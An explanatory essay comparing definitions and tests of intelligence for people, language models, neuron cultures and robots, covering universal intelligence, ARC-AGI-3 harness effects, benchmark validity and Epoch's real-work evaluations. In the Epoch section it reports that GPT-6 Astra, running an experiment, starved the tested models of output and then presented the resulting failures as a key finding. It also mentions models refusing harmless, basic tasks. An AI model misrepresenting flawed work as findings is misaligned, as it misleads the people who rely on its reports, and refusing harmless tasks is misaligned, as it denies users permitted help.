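In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an agent that keeps track of the results can do better than that. The formula needs no separate term for the goal, because changing what the environment rewards changes the goal. Legg and Hutter chose to set goals through rewards because tasks can't be explained in words to a dog or to most machines.

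Limiting the total reward to 1 also settles how to compare quick success with slow success. Suppose there were no limit, and one agent immediately found a way to earn 0.9 points a round, while another earned 0.2 a round for 80 rounds of exploring and 1 a round after that. After 100 rounds the first would lead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second would lead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to set a deadline that favours one agent. When the total is capped, rewards eventually have to shrink, and the environment determines how fast.

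The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents that reason this way. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Without that justification, the weights are only one convention among many.

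The formula gives sensible results for some simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess, would score very low because it fails in nearly every environment except chess. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and tries something random one time in ten, would score higher. The result for people is less clear. Legg and Hutter say that the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If that is true, the definition would do badly on similarity. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or anything else, because no program can compute K for every environment.

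### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. On one reference machine, the shortest description of X is 3 bits long and the shortest description of Y is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, and agent B scores 0.2 in X and 0.9 in Y. A's weighted total is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, and B's is 0.2/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.053.

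A reference machine is in effect a programming language, and anything the language has a built-in command for is shorter to describe. On a second machine, X might take 5 bits and Y might take 3.

| Agent | Score in X | Score in Y | Total on the first machine | Total on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.119 |

A leads on the first machine and B leads on the second, although neither agent has changed. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. A hundred extra bits hardly matter to the length of a million-bit description, but each extra bit halves the weight, and here a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the order.

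Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change in this way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the change can be. They used AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that gets the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. Whatever action AIXI takes first, there is an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Leike and Hutter chose another reference machine, on which this environment has such a short description that it receives, say, 99.9 per cent of the weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

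The result also works in the other direction. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with some choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective", though Hutter had helped invent it.

One could object that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and they expected the choice among those to make little difference for very capable agents. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that short translators let the chosen machine and a standard machine run each other's programs, but somebody would still have to choose the standard, and the requirement may not exclude much. On one of their rigged machines, AIXI follows an arbitrary routine as long as it expects the routine to earn at least a set fraction of the maximum reward. If the fraction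 is a thousandth, the rigged machine needs a translator of only about 10 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain the routine, so it is also fairly short if the routine is simple. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

Another proposal, from *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), is to use reference machines that treat rewards and punishments symmetrically, so that an agent's lucky gains in one environment are cancelled by losses in its mirror image. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores zero, which resolves the case of the agent that does nothing. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds some support by showing that a weak and a strong version of the symmetry condition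 are equivalent. But symmetry doesn't determine whether X or Y has the shorter description, so it would not settle the comparison between A and B.

People can also accept the dependence. The 2021 paper suggests that it "could be considered a feature", because there may be many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can choose a machine on which chess-like environments are easy to program. This is reasonable as long as people state which machine they used, but two people with different machines are then measuring different things. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) also makes the choice explicit, by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks.

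In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses a language model as the reference machine. The length of a description depends on how improbable its words are under the model, and he adds the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to carry it out. "The kings and queens of England" is then a short description of a list of names. On a minimal computer, which has no built-in information about England, a program would have to contain the names themselves. He applies this to problems such as continuing a sequence, rather than to the whole sum over environments. It is a practical solution, but it ties the measure to human culture, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours no species. Knowledge of English history also seems irrelevant to measuring the intelligence of a neuron culture.

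*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) traces the problem to an earlier step, the attempt to rate software on its own. What a program achieves depends on the interpreter that runs it and connects it to the world, so a claim about the program alone is subjective. The paper proposes treating intelligent behaviour as something that happens within the environment. This fits a neuron culture quite well, since the culture has no separate program to rate.

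Theorists still use the measure despite these objections. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI as the well-understood end point of a scale of machine intelligence. Both inventors of the measure co-wrote the paper with colleagues who work mostly at Google DeepMind.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Universal intelligence depends on how much reward an agent earns, regardless of how much it knew beforehand. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to Djordjevic's summary in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), this measure accounts for what is built into a system and how much experience it has had, and credits generalising rather than memorising a test.

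Ranking programs by how efficiently they learn can reverse their ranking by performance. Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game, each winning 50 per cent of its games at first. P practises for 10,000 games and then wins 90 per cent. Q practises for 100 games and then wins 70 per cent. P is the better player. But if efficiency is improvement divided by practice, P gained 40 percentage points, or 0.004 per game, and Q gained 20, or 0.2 per game, so Q learned fifty times as efficiently.

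The result depends on what counts as practice. If Q had already played 9,900 games of a similar card game, its rate would fall to 20 points over 10,000 games, or 0.002 per game, and P would be ahead again. Dividing improvement by practice is also crude, because the first 20 points are usually easier to gain than the next 20. P might have reached 70 per cent after its first 50 games. A fairer test would record how many games each program needed to reach the same level.

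A language model's head start is its training text, and a neuron culture's is hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Nobody has a unit for converting one into the other. Chollet's mathematics doesn't solve this problem in practice. Hernández-Orallo points out that ARC, the set of puzzles that grew out of Chollet's proposal, doesn't use the mathematics.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) treats efficiency as a separate dimension of intelligence. A language model with frozen parameters and fully predictable output can no longer learn, but Ng still calls it intelligent in a subject if it answers every question in that subject correctly. In his definition, a system receives examples of a concept and has to produce more. It succeeds if a chosen set of judges cannot tell the new examples from the originals, within a stated tolerance. Turing's game is a special case in which the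 examples are human replies and the judges are people.

This definition requires no goal, reward or language, so it can cover very different systems. Ng cites homing pigeons that, after 15 to 30 days of training, could classify microscope slides of breast tissue with up to 95 per cent accuracy. A pathologist and a program can take the same test. But Ng also accepts that a species expresses intelligence when it produces offspring, and that a company does when it keeps making products under one brand. Including these cases makes the definition too broad to satisfy Wang's version of similarity.

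### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no complete procedure for solving its problem. Resources are insufficient when it has a procedure but lacks the resources, usually time, to carry it out. The system has to cope with these conditions in general, so it must be finite, work in real time as new tasks arrive, and accept tasks its designers did not foresee.

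A courier can deliver 15 parcels in about 1.3 trillion different orders. A program that knows every travel time and has enough time to check every order can find the best one, but Wang counts this as computation, not intelligence. A courier who has to leave now, doesn't know the traffic and receives new parcels on the way has to rely on experience. Choices based on yesterday's traffic may make the round slower if today's traffic is different, but they still count as adaptation, because Wang judges an adjustment by the experience behind it and not by its success.

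He sees the opposite of intelligence as a fixed ability, which people call instinct in an animal and computation in a machine. He doesn't claim that intelligence is always better. A fixed ability is usually simpler and more efficient where conditions hardly change, and neither works where they change chaotically. He also excludes evolution, because its changes happen across generations and don't depend on any one animal's experience.

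One objection is that any system that solves a problem must have had enough knowledge and resources to solve it. Wang answers that the shortage exists when the system starts work, and that the definition concerns how the system operates generally, not how it handled one task. A harder objection is that every computer program follows an algorithm, so no program could qualify. He answers that an algorithm can govern each small step while the system combines the steps differently every time, depending on its experience and the time available. Somebody could write down the sequence afterwards and call it an algorithm, but it might never occur again. Wang designed the reasoning program NARS to work this way.

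Legg and Hutter disagree with Wang about including a limit on resources in the definition of intelligence. They consider it either superfluous, because every real system has one, or wrong. If somebody invented a vastly more powerful computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that AIXI basically tries every possibility, which people do not usually consider intelligent. The choice is again between behaviour and mechanism, because Legg and Hutter care about what an agent achieves and Wang cares about how it copes with limited resources.

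Wang also complains that in their framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. That seems too strong, since the environment's next signal depends on everything the agent has done. He may mean that the rule that produces the signals stays fixed, which is true. He admires their definition's exactness and simplicity and faults it on similarity and fruitfulness, but he doesn't call it wrong.

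Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, describes Wang's definition as well accepted but says many people object to it. Xu's own version requires only that resources be limited, not that they be insufficient. Ordinary machine learning then counts as intelligence, but a neural network is intelligent only while it is training. For general intelligence, Xu also requires an open environment, one that can change in ways the system has never met. In such an environment, knowledge and resources are again insufficient.

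These definitions could favour the neuron culture over the language model, because a culture that changes its firing after feedback is adapting. A language model with fixed parameters does not change from one conversation to the next, although it can use what it has read within a conversation, and the software around it may keep notes. It is unclear whether this counts as adaptation. Wang says that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring more forms of knowledge, reorganising its knowledge in more complicated ways, or adapting more efficiently. But he gives no unit for any of these and no way to combine them, so his definition is more useful for deciding whether a system is intelligent than for ranking two intelligent systems.

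### Energy as a common unit

Neurons and chips both use energy, so a definition that includes energy has at least one unit that applies to both. Djordjevic reviews several such definitions. Takahashi and Hayashi separately measure how much structure a system learns per joule and how much control it has over its future per joule. Fagan divides the goal-directed work a system does by the information it irreversibly uses up. Perrier's ratio relates energy to a score for behaviour.

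Djordjevic argues that these measures are incomplete because crystals, flames and hurricanes also build or maintain order, and nobody calls them intelligent. He therefore counts only useful structure, meaning information inside a system that helps it predict or control whatever matters for its survival or its goal. To measure how efficiently a system learns, he divides the useful information it gains by the energy it dissipates in gaining it.

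He illustrates this with a calculation. An agent sees two bits. The first determines the correct action, and the second is noise. Three imaginary agents each train for eight rounds. One learns the rule and stores only the first bit, one memorises both bits in a table, and one memorises only the noise. Physics sets a minimum energy that a computer must dissipate to erase a bit, so he counts energy in erasures. The last column scores, from 0 to 1, how widely each agent succeeds across 1,000 new settings with varying amounts of noise.

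| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Erasures | Useful bits per erasure | Success in training | Reach in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Memorises both bits | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Memorises the noise | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The first two agents are equally successful in training, and a measure of all stored information would rank the memoriser higher. Counting only useful bits removes that advantage, and the rule learner scores much higher on the test in new settings. But Djordjevic assigned the number of erasures to each design, and he knew which bit was useful because he wrote the task. With a language model, somebody has to decide which stored information matters, and for what. Djordjevic accepts this and makes the choice an explicit parameter of the definition.

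A finished system also has no learning efficiency, because it learns nothing new. Djordjevic says this doesn't mean it has no intelligence, and he measures the range of conditions in which a system succeeds separately from its efficiency. This addresses the example of the rat, because a single figure for intelligence per joule wouldn't show whether a system is capable or just uses little energy.

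### Prediction and benefit

Chen used Carnap's requirements to examine six kinds of definition, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction. He thought prediction explained the most and was practical to test, but did not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. For example, someone who correctly forecasts rain but leaves their umbrella at home gains nothing from the forecast. Chen therefore defined intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions, and called this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.

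He designed the definition to compare people with AI agents, which he assumes have senses and movement comparable to a person's. He also wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we compare two people or a person and a machine. The word "benefit" is hard to apply to language models. They learn by predicting text, and they do it extremely well, but most of the benefit seems to go to their users. The definition needs a rule about whose benefit counts before anyone can use it to rank a model against a person, let alone against a neuron culture.

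*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes to measure the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals or benefits. It answers critics who say this only redefines the word by arguing that the measure captures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, and otherwise still captures a real physical quantity that helps to explain things. The second half of that answer is weak by Carnap's standards, because the time someone takes to run 100 metres is also a real physical quantity but doesn't measure intelligence.

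### One word for three things

Carnap found that scholars of probability had been defining two different things. Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, says that existing definitions of intelligence concern three:

- Immediate intelligence is acting rationally here and now.
- Cumulative intelligence is immediate intelligence plus improvement over a lifetime.
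- Full-spectrum intelligence adds a long list of further abilities and qualities, including language, self-awareness, feelings, purpose, collaboration and education.

This explains some of the disagreements. A frozen language model that answers correctly can have immediate intelligence, which is close to Ng's definition, but it no longer has the cumulative kind that Wang and Chollet have in mind. Xu says a neural network stops being intelligent after training and Ng says it can still be intelligent, but they need not disagree about any fact. Full-spectrum intelligence is nearest to what many people expect from artificial general intelligence.

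Unlike Carnap, Rosenbloom thinks there may be a broader concept behind all three, and he tentatively suggests adaptivity. He looks for the feature that every definition of a concept can accept as necessary, and leaves everything disputed as optional. So far he has relied on published definitions and his own judgement, not on consulting other researchers. Adaptivity also fits immediate intelligence only in a very general sense, in which both a frozen model and a pocket calculator adapt their answers to each question.

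### What each definition suits

The table shows where each definition works best and where it fails.

| Definition | Suits | Cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Agents that people can describe mathematically, once they have stated a reference machine | An exact score for any real system, or a system that receives no rewards |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Systems that learn the same new skill and whose earlier experience is known | Systems that have stopped learning, or head starts with no common unit |
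| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Deciding whether a system can cope with tasks its designers did not foresee | A numerical ranking, or an expert system with fixed abilities |
| Producing examples of a concept (Ng) | Systems that can do the same narrow task, with or without a goal | Differences in how quickly the systems learned |
| Prediction and benefit (Chen) | People and AI agents that both predict and act | Systems for which nobody can say what counts as a benefit |
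| Useful structure and energy (Djordjevic) | Learning on different hardware, when researchers can measure the energy used | Systems whose useful information nobody has identified |

None of these definitions can establish whether a language model or a neuron culture is more intelligent overall. Ng's definition is enough to compare what they can do now, provided both can attempt the same task. To compare how much they learn from the same experience, Chollet's is the closest fit, because a simple game can give both of them feedback and a researcher can count the rounds. The researcher would also have to report what the model had already learned about such games from its training text, since that could account for most of any lead it has.

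## Turning the definition into a score

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, so anyone who wants a score has to replace the infinite list of environments with a test that can be finished. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed one, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the test measures how well an agent adapts across program-generated interactive environments, and it suits agents of very different speeds and levels of intelligence.

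In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a version of this test to people and to a program. The player moves around a handful of connected cells. Two objects also move around, one leaving rewards and the other leaving penalties. Random moves earn about zero on average, so a good score requires some grasp of how the objects move. The program scored about as well as the people. It used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation.

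Few people would conclude from this result that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took it as a reason to question the test, including the way it chooses environments. Small abstract environments suit Q-learning's table, and they give people little use for language or their knowledge of objects and other people. A test can therefore follow from a respectable definition, apply equally to people and programs, and still produce a score that hardly anyone believes, because the score depends heavily on decisions the definition leaves open.

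### Deciding what counts as the system

Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the third test, ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, gives two scores for one model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

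Most of the difference comes from the harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
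|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at high effort. Comparing scores at the same setting, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. More reasoning usually raises the score a great deal with the standard harness, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score.

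*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already identified the cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an even larger effect.

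Both scores are correct, but they suit different comparisons. The standard harness is useful for ranking models against one another because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because someone playing a game remembers what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize, however, believes a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This is true of the model when it is combined with OpenAI's method for keeping its memory.

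Adding tools also changes the system being tested. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program that modelled guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its trials had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

The human baseline involves similar decisions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96 per cent of levels. The median excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is probably harder to beat than a typical participant. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent, whereas ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games. Both can be right, since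 a game is solvable if some people solve it, even if others give up or waste many moves.

Even the cost of a human player depends on what it includes. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The energy a participant's brain used during a game would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

### Whether the test deserves its name

Da Silveira and Lopes explain that psychologists treat intelligence as a construct, something nobody observes directly and researchers infer from what people do. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is named after. In these terms, Lippmann was questioning the construct validity of the army tests.

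Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how the builders defined what they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. In a plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues write that very few of the benchmarks evaluate capabilities rigorously, which makes it hard to track progress or compare models. The review counts every benchmark equally, including ones that few developers use, so it doesn't show how good or bad the most quoted ones are.

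The same three points apply to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The tasks cover much less than that. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize accepts that the real world is more complex and open-ended. The scoring fits the definition well because it counts actions, which reflects how much experience an agent needed in a way that counting finished games would not.

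The effect of the harness reveals a weakness in the test, or at least in its standard version. If storing a model's reasoning differently raises the score from 55 to nearly 100 per cent, the standard version must partly measure how well a model performs despite losing its memory. Treating the lower score as a measure of how fast Astra learns a new game would badly underestimate Astra's learning speed.

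Two other checks don't require looking inside the test. One is to give the test to subjects whose difference nobody disputes. The 2011 test failed this check because it could not distinguish people from Q-learning. The other is to compare the score with different evidence about the same subject. OpenAI suspected the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 despite having solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. The suspicion was correct, but such a mismatch does not prove that a test is faulty, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still fail at things that most people find easy.

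### Whether a score means the same in people and machines

Journalists often report a model's IQ or its score on a college entrance exam. Chen complains that this ignores the differences between people and AI agents and misleads the public. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, so an examiner can use a person's IQ to infer something about abilities the test didn't measure. Before doing the same with a model, an examiner needs to know whether models' abilities correlate in a similar way.

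Psychologists often arrange human abilities in three layers. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which Da Silveira and Lopes describe, the general factor *g* is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid and crystallised intelligence are in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction and vocabulary are at the bottom.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for this structure in 591 language models. They used 12 tests that corresponded to four of the broad human abilities: fluid reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. They then analysed how scores correlated across models, much as Spearman had done across pupils. The scores correlated positively and fitted a general factor. Subject knowledge merged with reading and writing into one ability, although the human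 model separates them. A 2023 analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks by Ryan Burnell and colleagues favoured three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors may therefore depend on which models and tests the researchers include.

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, and something simpler than a shared ability, such as model size, could produce it. Suppose that one small model scores 30 in law and 50 in logic, and another scores 50 in law and 30 in logic. One large model scores 70 in law and 90 in logic, and another scores 90 in law and 70 in logic. Across all four models, the correlation between law and logic is 0.6. But within each pair, the model that is better at law is worse at logic. The positive correlation comes entirely from the large models being better at both.

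*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor models of benchmark scores confuse a model's size with its capability, and proposes a method that accounts for size separately. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. Public leaderboards also contain many retrained versions of the same few models, so several hundred entries may represent far fewer independent models. As with Spearman's factor in people, the correlations between scores do not by themselves show what causes them.

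Even a sound general factor might not be a factor of intelligence. In *Defining intelligence*, also from 2024, Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence in people and machines as a maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. They distinguish it from achievement, which is what somebody has learned to do through training. A student who has practised on hundreds of past papers may get top marks without being good at unfamiliar problems. Gignac and Szodorai argue that the usual ways of training and testing AI systems can be expected to produce achievement or expertise, and conclude that the evidence supports those terms better than "artificial intelligence".

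Their argument is convincing for exams and quizzes, because the questions resemble text that models have trained on. It is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize scored Astra on games outside the public set. Those games may still not be entirely new to a model, since a developer could train it on the 25 public games that anyone can play online. People who have played video games for years also have an advantage.

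Another way to compare people and machines is to check whether the same questions are hard for both. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

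Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which at least one model failed, and the human and model figures come from partly different sets of questions, so only their order is informative. Still, that order implies that a person and a model with the same total score probably earned it on different kinds of questions. Most people who can follow a chain of deductions can also count mugs, but an examiner who assumed the same about a model would often be wrong.

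### Best or reliable performance

Kelly and colleagues designed their exam mainly to measure how consistently models succeed. It has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. From those six runs, the researchers estimated the chance of a right answer on one try, at least one right answer in four tries, and four right answers in four tries.

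| Right answers in six runs | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The last column falls quickly because, if one of the six runs gives a wrong answer, only five of the 15 ways to pick four runs leave it out.

The strictest score requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, or sixteen out of sixteen. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent on one try but averaged 86 per cent on the strictest score. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score.

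Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all sixteen answers right only 61 per cent of the time if its mistakes fell at random. The leaders did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first with a strict score of 92.4 per cent, had a 97.9 per cent chance of at least one right answer in four tries and a 97.5 per cent chance of four right answers, so asking again hardly ever changed the result. It lost points on roughly a dozen questions that it got wrong nearly every time, although it could usually answer close variants of them.

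Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never got right and half from answers that changed between runs. Running a model several times and taking its most common answer would help with the changing answers, but not with the questions it always gets wrong.

The score to report depends on the definition. Universal intelligence is an expected reward, so the score on one try is the closest match. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as a maximal capacity, which fits the best of several tries. The eleven top-ranked models all score 100 per cent on the most lenient measure, which requires only one right answer out of sixteen in a family, so that measure cannot distinguish them. Someone who wants to leave a model to do a long job unsupervised needs the strict score, since an early mistake can spoil the rest of the work.

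Nobody knows how people would do on the strict score, because the four people tested answered only the original question in each family, once each. Kelly and colleagues kept only the families in which at least three of the four succeeded, and 90.8 per cent of the human answers to the remaining questions were right. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's 92.4 per cent, which required sixteen successes rather than one. We also can't conclude from the fall from 97 to 86 per cent that models are less consistent than people, whose score might well have fallen further.

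The exam is also a poor measure of how reliable models are on everyday questions, because it included only questions that at least one model on a panel had failed. Most of the models that Kelly and colleagues ranked came out after the questions were finished, so nobody had picked questions to defeat those models. Still, everyday reliability is probably higher than the exam scores suggest. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, instead follows the principle that researchers should establish, independently of how models perform, what people can solve.

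Settings and scoring rules also affect the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent at low reasoning effort. Refusals count as failures because Kelly and colleagues think a model should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. If refusals counted as right answers, Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent.

### Checking an index against real work

Since no single test covers everything, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A combined score can hide differences that matter for a particular job. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 90. Both average 75, but for a job that is four-fifths programming, weighting the scores to match gives the first model 66 and the second 84.

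Epoch's figures contain a milder example. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. The order reverses on software engineering benchmarks alone, where Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167.

Epoch also tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the output by the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65 per cent in October 2026. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although these successors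 were nearly level on the index. None of the six models in that study met the employee standard on any task.

A model that scores 65 per cent may not be able to do 65 per cent of the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may be earning the easier points. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who received the report would have to notice the error and redo the analysis, which might take more time than the rest of the work had saved.

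The 17-point gap shows that the index missed something important to Epoch, but not that Fable 5.2 is more capable in general. Epoch's tasks come from one research group, and some of them depend on its taste. When it asked for a chart in its own style, for example, Fable 5.1 produced one that was too cluttered. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they rated it poor at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most, and left out others such as government and real estate. The two tests, both built from real work, favour different models, so someone choosing between the models would have to ask which set of tasks is more like their own.

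Epoch's scores are also hard to track over time. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay low while models take over more of the work. The list of removed tasks would then be a better record of progress than the average.

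## Comparing machines made of different things

Researchers can use ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch's office tasks to rank two language models because both models can take the same test in the same form. A legged robot and a dish of neurons cannot take either test, so to compare systems that share no material or body, researchers look for a quantity they can measure in both. They have tried the energy used in walking, how much of a movement the body produces without the controller, and success at a game simple enough for both cells and programs.

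### Energy per metre walked

Hoffmann and Pfeifer's efficiency figure for walkers is motor work divided by weight times distance. It has no units, so it applies equally to robots and people. Lifting a machine takes work equal to its weight times the height, so the figure can be converted to a height. Over 100 metres of level ground, the Cornell robot's motors, at 0.055, did enough work to lift it 5.5 metres, and Asimo's, at 1.6, did enough to lift it 160 metres.

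The figures include only the motors' mechanical work. For example, a 10-kilogram robot weighs about 98 newtons. If it walks at half a metre per second, its weight times its speed is 49 watts, and a figure of 0.055 means its motors deliver 2.7 watts of mechanical power. If the processor and sensors draw another 20 watts, the figure rises to 0.46, more than eight times as much, although the robot walks as before. Motors also lose electricity as heat, and a stiff motor can draw current just to hold a joint still. Anyone comparing two robots therefore has to specify whether the figures cover only motor work or everything that drains the battery.

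A passive walker has no motors, but gravity does work on it equal to its weight times the height it loses. At a steady pace, its figure is the steepness of the slope, so it scores 0.05 on a slope that drops 1 metre in 20. People also score about 0.05. A loaded cart whose wheels resist with a hundredth of its weight scores 0.01, which is lower than the walkers, Asimo and people. The cart is not more intelligent than the person pushing it, so a low figure can't by itself be a measure of intelligence.

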